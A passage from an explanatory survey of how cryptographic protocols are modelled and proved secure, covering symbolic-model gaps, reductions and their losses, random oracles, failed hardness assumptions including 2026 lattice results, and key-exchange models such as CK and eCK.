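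The third flaw was already known. Let's Encrypt, the most widely used certificate authority, issues website certificates through a protocol called ACME. In a 2015 draft, the authority sent the site's owner a random token, and the owner published a signature on it in the site's domain-name records. An attacker could request a certificate for the same site, receive a new token, and compute a key pair under which the owner's old signature was valid for that token. The authority would find the signature in the site's records and issue the certificate. Someone pointed this out on the standards group's mailing list six weeks before major browsers added Let's Encrypt to the authorities they trust, and the group replaced the signature with a hash. Two years later, a published ProVerif analysis still rated the flawed draft above an earlier one without the flaw, because the analysis used the old signature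 equation.

Software libraries also differed in these behaviours. Jackson and colleagues found that LibSodium rejected the special keys that make Ed25519 signatures collide, while three other libraries, including the verified library HACL*, accepted them. The maintainers fixed the problem or agreed to fix it.

### Hash functions with known weaknesses

Symbolic models usually idealise hash functions even more than signatures. The symbol *H* appears in no equation, so two different inputs never have the same hash, and nobody can compute *H*(*x*) without knowing *x*. In practice, researchers can produce collisions, meaning two inputs with the same hash, for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. Many others, including the widely used SHA-256, allow length extension, which lets anyone who has *H*(*x*) compute the hash of *x* followed by a text of their choice, without knowing *x*. In 2009, a length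 extension attack broke the programming interface of the photo site Flickr.

*Hash Gone Bad* (Cheval, Cremers and colleagues, 2023) arranges weaknesses in hash functions as a lattice, an ordering in which some attacker models are stronger than others and some cannot be compared. The lattice has four dimensions: which collisions the attacker can find, whether he can extend hashes, whether he can influence their values, and whether a hash reveals its input. Combining the levels of each dimension gives 264 attacker models, ranging from a perfect hash function at the bottom to one with all the weaknesses at the top.

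The ordering saves work because an attack in one model also succeeds in every stronger model, and a proof in one model also holds in every weaker one. About two thirds of the roughly 5,000 combinations of protocol, property and attacker model therefore needed no run of Tamarin. Each protocol ends up with a short list of the weakest attackers that break it and the strongest ones it withstands, from which an engineer can see what the protocol needs from its hash function.

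Cheval and colleagues analysed 20 protocols, 15 of them from existing models. They first tried simple equations, such as one stating that two fixed constants have the same hash. With an equation that lets a hash reveal its input, Tamarin found potential attacks on secrecy in many protocols. Without that equation, it found only one potential attack across all 20, because the attacker could not choose which inputs collided. For the five new models, they wrote a more detailed description that lets the attacker choose them.

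One of these five is Sigma′, a simplified protocol with logic similar to that of TLS and SSH. Each party signs a hash of the messages it has sent and received. If an attacker in the middle changes the messages, the two parties' hashes should differ. But with MD5 and SHA-1, an attacker can take two different beginnings and compute an ending for each that gives both the same hash. He puts these endings into fields meant for additional information. He can then add *B*'s genuine message to both versions, and the hashes still match because of length extension. Both signatures pass, and the attacker shares one key with *A* and another with *B*. Finding the collision takes about 2³⁹ steps for MD5 and 2⁶³·⁴ for SHA-1.

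Bhargavan and Leurent had worked out this attack by hand in 2016. The automated search found it again, along with every other previously reported attack on the 20 protocols that exploits weak hash functions. Of the ten main attacks that Cheval and colleagues list, four were known, one is a variant of a known attack, and five are new. None of the new attacks was serious enough to require warning a vendor, and some work only against software that is unusually lenient about message formats. The main result so far is therefore that the search can replace difficult manual analysis.

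Some of the attacks need no weakness in the hash function. If a program joins two fields of variable length before hashing them, "ab" and "c" give the same input as "a" and "bc". The symbolic model represents the two fields as a pair whose parts stay separate, so it cannot represent this problem. An early version of the European Union's gateway for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps had such a flaw, which would have let countries deny having uploaded data. The developers fixed the flaw before deployment.

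Hernández-Sánchez and Escobar (2025), in *Hash Functions Vulnerabilities*, reproduced two of the Sigma′ attacks with another tool, Maude-NPA. They also found a new attack on a distance-bounding protocol, which is meant to establish how far away a device is. The search for one of the Sigma′ attacks was much slower, taking between 6.7 hours and 5.5 days depending on how they modelled the hash function.

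### A proof with encryption and a protocol with exclusive-or

In the signature and hash cases, the protocol's designers used standard algorithms, and the model gave those algorithms stronger properties than they have. In a case from the 1990s, the model used a different operation from the one in the protocol. Paulson (1997), in *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, analysed a design by John Bull that lets any number of participants form a chain. *A* contacts *B*, *B* contacts *C*, and so on, until the last participant passes the accumulated requests to a server. The server creates a session key for each pair of neighbours and sends each key twice, once for each neighbour. Paulson proved that a key for two honest neighbours never reaches the attacker, even if others in the chain are dishonest.

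The analysis improved the protocol. In Bull's version, a participant in the middle received two keys and could tell which neighbour each one was for only from their order, so an intruder could swap them. Paulson added the neighbour's name to each message, and the designers adopted the change.

But the original protocol hid each key with exclusive-or (⊕) instead of ordinary encryption, to avoid American export controls. Exclusive-or compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Combining a key with a random-looking string *h* hides the key, and combining the result with *h* again recovers it. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or and thought this feature rather silly, so he modelled encryption instead.

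Each participant's *h* was a hash of a long-term key and a nonce, and the server used it for both of that participant's session keys. An eavesdropper who saw *B*'s two messages could combine them:

(*Kab* ⊕ *h*) ⊕ (*Kbc* ⊕ *h*) = *Kab* ⊕ *Kbc*

The two copies of *h* cancel. *C* legitimately holds *Kbc*, so it can compute *Kab*, the key that *A* and *B* share. The same calculation works at every link. *Incorrect Implementation* points out that anyone who knows one session key can therefore compute all the others. Ryan and Schneider (1998) published the attack as "a cautionary tale".

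Paulson noted at the time that the attack does not contradict his theorem, and he thought it better to verify a protocol and its encryption separately. Ryan and Schneider concluded, as Paulson later reported, that proving an abstract protocol correct does not make an implementation correct, even if its encryption seems correct in isolation. The details of the attack support their view. Exclusive-or with a random string hides a message perfectly as long as the string is never reused, so a separate check of the encryption could have succeeded even though the protocol used it unsafely. Separate verification works only if the protocol proof also shows that the protocol meets the conditions under which the encryption is safe.

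### When a symbolic proof carries over

A computational soundness theorem is meant to state such conditions once for many protocols. Under such a theorem, if the cryptography meets certain definitions and the symbolic attacker cannot break a protocol, then no efficient algorithm working on actual bit strings can break it either.

*Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) proved an early theorem of this kind for encryption with shared keys. The paper puts a box, □, in place of every part of a message that the attacker cannot decrypt, and calls two messages equivalent if the resulting patterns are the same. Both {0}*K* and {1}*K* become □, so they are equivalent. If the attacker also receives *K*, he can decrypt them, and the patterns differ. The theorem says that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the bit-string versions of equivalent messages, except with negligible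 probability.

The theorem excludes key cycles, the simplest of which is a key encrypted under itself. Symbolic models generally allow key cycles, but the usual computational definitions do not guarantee security for them. The theorem also assumes that encryption hides the length of a message, which *Soundness and Completeness of Formal Encryption* (Adão, Bana and colleagues, 2009) criticises as too strong. It considers only attackers who listen, so it does not cover active attacks such as Lowe's.

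In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) extended the idea to attackers who also send messages. They defined an ideal library of cryptographic operations, which works much like the symbolic model, and a real library that uses actual algorithms. They proved that every attack on the real library has a counterpart on the ideal one that looks the same to users. Any protocol secure with the ideal library is therefore secure with the real one. They used this result to show that Lowe's repaired version of Needham–Schroeder withstands any efficient attacker, given sufficiently strong encryption with some additions such as type labels.

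The ideal library differs from the usual Dolev–Yao model, so earlier proofs of the repaired protocol did not carry over, and Backes and colleagues had to write a new one. The soundness proof is long and done by hand, and they encourage readers to double-check it.

They also remarked in 2008 that nobody had yet broken a symbolically proved protocol that used standard, provably secure cryptography. The WS-Security and DRKey attacks have since broken such protocols. Checking the conditions of a soundness theorem would have exposed the risk, because those conditions must be explicit. As Jackson and colleagues note, one such theorem for signatures requires that each signature be valid for only one public key and one message. The old equation assumes this implicitly, and real protocols often cannot guarantee it.

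Exclusive-or raises greater difficulties. In the usual symbolic model, an attacker who sees the exclusive-or of two unknown messages learns neither. Backes and Pfitzmann (2009), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR*, point out that a codebreaker can recover both messages if they are long English texts. The symbolic attacker must therefore be able to separate the components unless one of them is random. With this change, they prove soundness against eavesdroppers. They also show that the strong kind of soundness achieved for encryption is impossible in general against active attackers. The proof technique has to translate each string the attacker sends into a symbolic term, but the result of an exclusive-or does not reliably reveal which messages were combined.

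Hashing poses a different problem, which Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) describe in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes*. The translation may have to produce a hash value before it has the message. If the message later becomes known, anyone can hash it and see that the value is wrong. Soundness does hold if one treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealisation that returns a random value for each new input, or if protocols hash only single nonces.

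These impossibility results rule out a general theorem of this strength for two operations that many protocols use. They are not attacks, and weaker guarantees or proofs about particular protocols may still be possible.

### Listing what the attacker cannot do

Bana and Comon-Lundh proposed listing what the attacker cannot do, such as distinguish two ciphertexts, rather than what he can do. The attacker is allowed everything else. Barthe describes Squirrel, a proof assistant built on this approach.

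*CryptoVampire*, by Jeanteur, Kovács and colleagues, illustrates it with a radio tag that sends a reader a nonce *n* and a MAC of *n* under a key the two share. Under one rule, a MAC passes the check only if someone has used the key for another purpose or a key holder has already computed a MAC of the same message. The protocol uses the key only for these MACs, so if the reader accepts a nonce, the tag must have sent it. The rule follows from the standard computational definition of an unforgeable MAC, so the conclusion holds for real algorithms that meet that definition.

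This changes the effect of an oversight. Forgetting a power in a Dolev–Yao model can lead researchers to prove an insecure protocol secure, whereas forgetting a restriction in Squirrel makes the attacker too strong, so the proof fails. For instance, key substitution remains possible unless a rule forbids it, and that rule cannot be derived from unforgeability alone. Jackson and colleagues apply the same principle by letting the attacker decide the result of unspecified signature checks.

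Squirrel's proofs require a user with expertise in both cryptography and logic. *CryptoVerif* (2023) reports that they also gave a weaker guarantee than usual at the time, because the number of sessions had to stay below a fixed bound. The standard definition lets that number grow with the length of the keys. CryptoVampire automates some of the proof work. It proved all the single-run properties in Squirrel's library of examples, each within milliseconds, but it does not yet handle properties that compare runs.

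## The computational adversary and its hardness assumptions

In the computational model, messages are bit strings and the adversary is any algorithm that finishes within a time limit. It may flip bits, look for algebraic coincidences or use an unpublished method. The model doesn't list the operations it may use, so nobody can weaken the adversary by leaving one out. A security definition can still omit a property that a protocol needs, as the signature attacks showed.

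The model limits the attacker's time, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. It also allows a small chance of success, because an attacker can always guess a 128-bit key on the first attempt with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The adversary is therefore a probabilistic algorithm, one that can make random choices, and a proof shows only that it rarely succeeds.

Theorists usually state both limits asymptotically. The attacker must run in polynomial time, and his chance of success must shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. Asymptotic limits describe what happens as keys grow indefinitely, but a deployed system uses keys of one particular length. Applied cryptographers therefore often prefer concrete security, which puts numbers on the attacker's running time and probability of success.

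### A game for signatures

A security game is an experiment between the adversary and a challenger, who plays the honest users. The standard game for digital signatures has three steps:

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary sends messages of his choice, and the challenger signs each one. He can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
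3. The adversary outputs a message and a signature.

The adversary wins if the signature is valid and he never asked for a signature on that message. A scheme is unforgeable if no adversary within the time limit wins with more than a tiny probability.

The adversary's advantage is how much better he does than he would by guessing. A guessed signature is almost never valid, so in the signature game his advantage is his probability of winning. In the usual game for encryption, he submits two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to say which it was. Guessing would be right half the time, so only the excess over one half counts as his advantage.

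The game deliberately favors the attacker. It lets the attacker obtain signatures on any messages it chooses, which few people would allow in practice, although many servers sign data that includes a stranger's nonce. A forgery on meaningless text also counts as a win, because no one can know in advance which texts will mean something to a future application.

### What a reduction does

No one can test every algorithm, so a security proof has to rule out attackers indirectly. It uses a reduction, which turns any attacker that breaks the scheme into an algorithm that solves a problem believed to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists.

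In RSA signatures, for example, the public key consists of a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. Anyone can raise a number to the power *e* modulo *N* (keeping only the remainder after division by *N*), but finding the *e*-th root of a random number modulo *N* seems infeasible without the primes. To sign a message *m*, the owner hashes it to a number *H*(*m*) and takes the *e*-th root. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power *e* and comparing the result with *H*(*m*).

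Suppose an algorithm *A* can forge such signatures. The reduction is a second algorithm, *B*, which receives *N*, *e* and a random number *y* and has to find the *e*-th root of *y*. *B* runs *A* and plays the challenger without knowing the primes. The proof treats *H* as a random oracle, so *A* has to ask for every hash value, and *B* supplies the answers:

1. *B* guesses in advance which of *A*'s hash queries will concern the message that *A* later forges.
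2. For every other message, *B* picks a random number *r* and gives *r*ᵉ as the hash. This looks random to *A*, and *B* already knows the signature, which is *r*.
3. For the guessed message, *B* gives *y* as the hash.
4. If *A* forges a signature on the guessed message, that signature is the *e*-th root of *y*, and *B* has solved its problem.

If *A* makes *q* hash queries, the guess is right about once in *q* attempts, so *B* succeeds with roughly 1/*q* of *A*'s probability, in about the same time. The existence of *B* is enough to show that forging signatures is at most *q* times easier, in terms of success probability, than taking roots modulo *N*.

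### What the reduction loses

Most concrete security theorems have the form of this inequality:

Adv(*A*) ≤ ℓ · Adv(*B*)

Adv is the advantage, and ℓ is the loss of the reduction, which is *q* in the RSA example. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if ℓ is a small constant.

The loss matters most for protocols that run many sessions. A simple reduction for key exchange guesses which session the adversary will attack and embeds its hard problem there, so the loss equals the number of sessions. If it has to guess the sessions at both ends of the connection, the loss is the square of that number. Suppose the underlying problem has 128-bit security, meaning that no attacker of the permitted size has an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸. With 2³² sessions, a loss equal to the number of sessions gives a bound of 2³² × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁹⁶ on the adversary's advantage, or 96 bits of security, while a squared loss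 leaves only 64 bits.

| Number of sessions | Guarantee if ℓ is the number of sessions | Guarantee if ℓ is its square |
|---|---|---|
| 2³² | 96 bits | 64 bits |
| 2⁴⁵ | 83 bits | 38 bits |

The second row corresponds to about a billion users with some 33,000 connections each, which is plausible for TLS. The latest version, TLS 1.3, had security proofs before it became a standard, but Davis, Diemert and colleagues write in *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode* that those proofs had up to a squared loss. Getting from 38 bits back to 128 would require an underlying problem with 218-bit security. The elliptic-curve groups that TLS usually uses for the Diffie–Hellman exchange would then need about 2⁴³⁶ elements instead of 2²⁵⁶, and RSA keys would need more than 10,000 bits instead of 3,072. In practice, people use the standard sizes and ignore the loss.

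A 38-bit guarantee for TLS means only that the theorem does not exclude an attack with that chance of success, not that anyone can break TLS in 2³⁸ steps. Sometimes, though, the loss corresponds to a real attack. Suppose 2³² users each have a 128-bit key for a message authentication code, and all of them have authenticated the same message. An attacker who wants any one of the keys needs only about 2⁹⁶ guesses, because each guess could match any of the 2³² keys. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar drew attention to attacks of this kind in 2011.

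Better proofs can remove some losses. In a Diffie–Hellman protocol, the reduction can create many versions of one hard problem by adding a fresh random number to the secret exponent each time. It can then embed a version in every session, so it no longer has to guess. Two groups used this technique to prove tight security for the full TLS 1.3 handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the keys. But they assumed that the signature scheme was tightly secure even when the attacker faces many users and can corrupt some of them. Davis and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this for any signature scheme in the standard, and known impossibility results are an obstacle to doing so.

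The tight proofs also treated steps in the calculation of session keys as independent random oracles, although TLS uses the same hash function for all of them and elsewhere in the protocol. Davis and colleagues studied handshakes that start from a key the parties already share, as when a browser resumes an earlier connection. They proved that the twelve separate oracles in their model can soundly replace the single hash function, provided that function itself behaves like a random oracle. The argument failed for the configuration that uses only the shared key and the hash function SHA-384, because TLS does not separate the function's different uses clearly enough. For the other configurations, their bounds improve on earlier ones by 15 to 53 bits without a Diffie–Hellman exchange and by 60 to 131 bits with one.

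### The dispute with Koblitz and Menezes

Losses of this size are one reason why Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising the field's use of the word "proof". Koblitz co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes helped design the key-agreement protocol MQV. Their series of critical papers began in 2004, and *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) reviews it. They call "provable security" an oxymoron. Like Murray and van Oorschot, they worry that non-specialists read too much into a proof. They would prefer the word "argument", which invites people to read and question the reasoning.

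A security proof can be divided into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and there are examples of failure in each. Even widely used definitions can be unclear. In 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found several discrepancies in the standard game for public-key encryption, which researchers had thought unambiguous.

A security proof can miss an attack if it models a protocol slightly different from the one in use, as happened with Bluetooth pairing. Two devices agree on a key by an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange, and each then displays a six-digit number. If the numbers match, the owner presses a button. Lindell published a proof for this method in 2009, but in 2018 Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The devices exchange points with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, but the six-digit number depended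 only on *x*. An attacker between the devices could therefore alter *y* without changing the number, and about a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key the attacker knew. The attack fails against the protocol in Lindell's proof, which treated each point as a single abstract object, all of which went into the number.

Designers may also remove a safeguard because a proof seems to make it unnecessary. For example, when Hugo Krawczyk designed a variant of MQV with a security proof, he left out a check on public keys that the original designers had included to stop a known attack. His proof had flaws, and the attack worked on some versions of the new protocol.

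Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argued that the critics had made basic philosophical errors and misunderstood a quarter century of theoretical research in cryptography. Jonathan Katz, another cryptographer, said it would be "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

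Koblitz and Menezes now quote Katz with approval. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, and that a failed proof can point to a weakness. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a practitioner may conclude from a theorem, and here the critics have the stronger case. The Bluetooth proof did not help people whose devices ran a slightly different protocol. But in the TLS work, researchers answered two of the critics' complaints, loose bounds and unjustified idealisation, with better proofs.

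The hardest complaint to answer this way is that a published proof may be wrong. OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages and protecting them against changes at the same time. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2019 Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can forge others, and extended the attack to reading encrypted messages. The proof relied on a theorem about a component that was valid only if the component was used in a certain way. OCB2's treatment of the last block of a message violated that condition, which experts overlooked for about fourteen years. The underlying cipher was sound, and two other versions of OCB did not have the flaw.

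### Random oracles and the Fiat–Shamir transform

The proof for RSA signatures depended on *B* choosing the hash values. This is possible only in the random oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway proposed in 1993. In this model, everyone, including the attacker, has to get hash values from a black box that answers each new input at random. A real hash function, however, is a short public program that anyone can read, run or build into another program.

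In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual hash function. The schemes they constructed were artificial, and for years many cryptographers regarded the result as a curiosity. Koblitz and Menezes consider random oracles much less risky than the abstract-group assumption, which failed in the Bluetooth case.

A 2025 result brought the problem much closer to practice. It concerns proof systems in which a powerful computer convinces others that it has run a program correctly. Blockchains use these systems so that other computers need not run the program again. In the interactive version, the prover commits to some values, and the verifier then asks random questions. A cheating prover could answer only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and it does not know in advance which ones the verifier will ask.

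The Fiat–Shamir transform, published in 1986, makes an interactive proof non-interactive. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the hash as the next challenge, producing a single file that anyone can check later. If the hash function is modelled as a random oracle, this is about as safe as a live verifier, because the prover cannot predict the challenge before committing.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that the reasoning fails for a standard proof system of this kind, whichever hash function it uses. They constructed programs for which a cheating prover can get a false output accepted. Such a program contains the hash function, so it can compute the verifier's questions in advance. No program in the random oracle model can do this, because a random oracle has no code to copy. They also showed that for any program and any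 desired output, there is another program with identical behaviour for which the prover can "prove" that output, so whether a proof is trustworthy depends on how the program is written as well as what it computes.

The attack requires a program that the attacker has designed or influenced. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir signatures are not exposed in the same way, because they prove only that the signer knows a private key, and no one can hide a hash function in that statement. For systems that accept programs from strangers, one defence is a hash function too complex for those programs to compute. Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed a modified transform that adds a special kind of computational puzzle, and proved it secure in an extended random oracle model that can represent such attacks. Their proof is stronger evidence of security than earlier proofs gave, but it still assumes an idealised hash function.

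### Assumptions about what nobody can compute

Even a tight reduction without random oracles relies on the assumption that some problem is hard. This is a claim about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers can't prove such claims for the problems they use. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor large numbers would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. The evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried and failed to refute it, so the evidence is only as strong as their efforts.

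That evidence can collapse suddenly, as it did for SIKE, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose SIKE as one of four candidates for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the private key for the smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

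SIKE's private key was a secret map, called an isogeny, from one elliptic curve to another. Finding a map between two given curves seems to be hard, but to complete the exchange, each party also had to publish where its secret map sends certain points. The designers assumed that this extra information did not help an attacker, but Castryck and Decru used it, together with a theorem from 1997, to reconstruct the map. Christophe Petit had already shown in 2017 that the extra points weakened certain variants. The reduction from SIKE to its assumption was still correct. Isogeny schemes that do not publish such points survived because they rely on a different assumption.

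Assumptions outside cryptography can fail too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to find values that make a logical formula true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal AI system had disproved the hypothesis. The result does not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem, but it has already led to attacks that are slightly faster asymptotically on some of the lattice problems described below.

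### How the definition changes for a quantum attacker

To define security against quantum computers, cryptographers let the adversary run any quantum algorithm within the time limit. The honest parties still use ordinary computers and exchange ordinary bits.

Several hardness assumptions fail if the adversary has a large enough quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so such a computer would break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, including its elliptic-curve version. Lov Grover's search algorithm would find a cipher's 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. But the steps must run one after another, and spreading the work over many machines helps much less than in an ordinary search.

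Some proofs also fail against a quantum attacker even though their assumptions still hold. Such an attacker can run a hash function on a superposition, a quantum state that combines many inputs, so the random oracle model has to allow superposition queries. In the RSA proof, *B* read each query and recognised the message it had guessed. Reading a superposition disturbs it, and *A* might detect the change. Other reductions save the adversary's state, let it finish, and then run it again from the saved point with a different question. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so these reductions also need a new argument. Researchers have found replacements for many of these techniques, often with a larger loss.

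Modellers must also decide whether the attacker can send quantum superpositions to the honest parties. In 2016 Kaplan and colleagues showed that several widely used message authentication codes fail completely against an attacker who can. Such attacks require the honest device to process quantum states, which today's devices do not do. A proof of security against this attacker therefore gives a wide margin of safety, but a successful attack in this model is little evidence that a server accepting only bits is vulnerable.

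An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so today's encryption has to resist future attackers. A forged signature, however, is useful only if someone still accepts signatures of that kind. Operators have therefore generally replaced their key exchange before their signatures.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The main replacements for RSA and Diffie–Hellman are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A central problem is learning with errors (LWE). Someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about them, adding a small random error to each result. School algebra would reveal the secret if there were no errors, but with them, recovering it amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which seems to be hard even for quantum computers.

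Plain LWE needs large keys. The NIST standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) save space by using structured lattices. They replace single numbers with polynomials that have *n* coefficients. The secret consists of a few such polynomials, and their number *k* is called the rank. An attacker might be able to exploit this structure.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with machine-checked proofs of results that an internal Claude model had found. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. For a fixed rank, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

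Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, knew only the paper's title when he wrote about it in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026). He concluded that these structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalled asking in 2022 why the standards did not accept larger keys in return for less structure. After the paper came out, he added that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

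ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*, which happens to make the attack harder, as *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains. The report comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. With the help of AI models, the panel optimised the attack and estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need much less computation and are still far from feasible.

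| Target | What the results changed |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their standard sizes | Not broken; the new attack costs vastly more than the best earlier ones |
| Certain structured-lattice problems of fixed rank, as *n* grows, against quantum computers | Much weaker than cryptographers had believed |
| Mainstream lattice schemes against ordinary computers | Anthropic found no better attack |
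| Unstructured lattices against quantum computers | Anthropic found no better attack, and other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind them |

Many cryptographers had expected the running time of quantum attacks to grow about as steeply for structured lattices as for unstructured ones, but for large *n* it does not. A quasi-polynomial attack would not refute a formal assumption that excludes only polynomial-time attacks, because it is slower than polynomial time. Such an assumption therefore implies little about the security of a particular key size. If the running time were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, it would be only 2⁶⁴ for *n* = 256. The constants and the dependence on rank that the asymptotic formula hides make the difference between 2⁶⁴ and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

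NIST (2026) said in a statement on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, since hastily changing keys or algorithms would be riskier than the attack (Ryan, 2026). Anthropic, however, said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

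These judgements are compatible, because today's attack is useless against the standards but opens a new line of research. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing to move away from RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations so that one failed assumption does not expose everything.

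### Weaknesses without published details

Days later, news came of failures in other assumptions. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not published their methods or named the affected systems.

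In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer the target from the advice that the US National Security Agency issued at the same time. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and larger curves might remain usable for a while. This is an informed guess that neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed. If it is right, the TLS proofs remain valid as mathematics, but at the usual curve size their central assumption is false or gives much less than the 128 bits of security used in the calculations above. Engineers who read those proofs cannot check this themselves, because a hardness assumption also rules out efficient algorithms that their discoverers keep secret.

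## Stolen keys, dishonest participants and attackers who fear detection

An attacker who has copied a private key does not need to solve a hard problem. Keys leak through stolen laptops, careless backups and bribed employees, but a well-designed protocol limits the damage. To prove this, modellers let the adversary ask for secrets and then show which conversations remain safe.

### Reveal queries and freshness

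Cryptographers have worked this out in most detail for key exchange, where two parties use their long-term keys to agree on a new session key. One run of the protocol at one party is a session, and a party can have many sessions open at once. The adversary controls the network and can also make reveal queries, of which Stebila (2018), in *Provable security of Internet cryptography protocols*, lists four:

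| Query | What the adversary receives | How this might happen in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term key | A party's long-term private key | Someone copies the key file from a server |
| Session key | The key from one session | An application writes the key to a log |
| Session state | What a party holds in memory during one session | Malware reads the memory |
| Randomness | The random numbers a party used in one session | The random number generator is predictable |

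The adversary then chooses a session to attack. The challenger tosses a coin and gives him either the real session key or a random string of the same length, and he has to say which it is. He could always win by asking for that session's key, so the model needs a freshness rule, which excludes queries that make winning trivial. The rule also has to cover the session at the other end, because it holds the same key.

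Stebila notes that the models in the literature differ in which combinations of queries they prohibit. These choices largely determine how strong a theorem is, because each permitted combination represents a theft that the protocol must withstand.

### One exchange, several thefts

Suppose that, as in Station-to-Station, *A* and *B* exchange *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ and compute the session key from *g*ˣʸ, but that each signs both names as well as both values. The effect of a theft depends on what the adversary takes and when:

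| The adversary obtains | Result | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Both signing keys, after the session | He still cannot compute *g*ˣʸ, because the signing keys do not reveal *x* or *y* | Forward secrecy |
| *A*'s signing key, before the session | He can pose as *A* to others, but he cannot pose as *B* to *A* | Resistance to key-compromise impersonation |
| *B*'s signing key, before the session | He signs a value of his own as *B* and shares a key with *A* | None: every freshness rule has to exclude this |
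| *x*, at any time | He computes *g*ˣʸ from *x* and *g*ʸ | None: models disagree on whether to exclude this |

Not every Diffie–Hellman protocol has the two properties in the table. Suppose *A* and *B* had permanent secrets *a* and *b*, published *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, and always used *g*ᵃᵇ as their key. An attacker who stole *a* could decrypt all the traffic he had recorded between them. He could also pose as *B* to *A*, because that requires only *g*ᵃᵇ, which he can compute from *a* and *g*ᵇ.

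### The Canetti–Krawczyk model and its extension

Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published their model, known as CK, in 2001. Five years later, LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin (2006), in *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange*, proposed the extended model, eCK. The main differences are these:

| | CK | eCK |
|---|---|---|
| Query for the secrets of a single session | Session state | Randomness |
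| Use of that query on the attacked session | Prohibited | Permitted, unless the adversary also takes the same party's long-term key |
| Theft of a party's own long-term key before its session | Not covered | Covered |

The signed exchange above fails in eCK, because the adversary may ask for *x*. LaMacchia and colleagues designed the NAXOS protocol to withstand this. *A* uses a hash of *x* and *A*'s long-term key as the exponent instead of *x* itself, so an attacker needs both secrets to compute it. They also pointed out that signing uses random numbers too, and that a secure signed exchange can become vulnerable if those leak. With the DSA signature scheme, for example, an attacker who learns the random number used in a single signature can compute the private key and impersonate the signer from then on.

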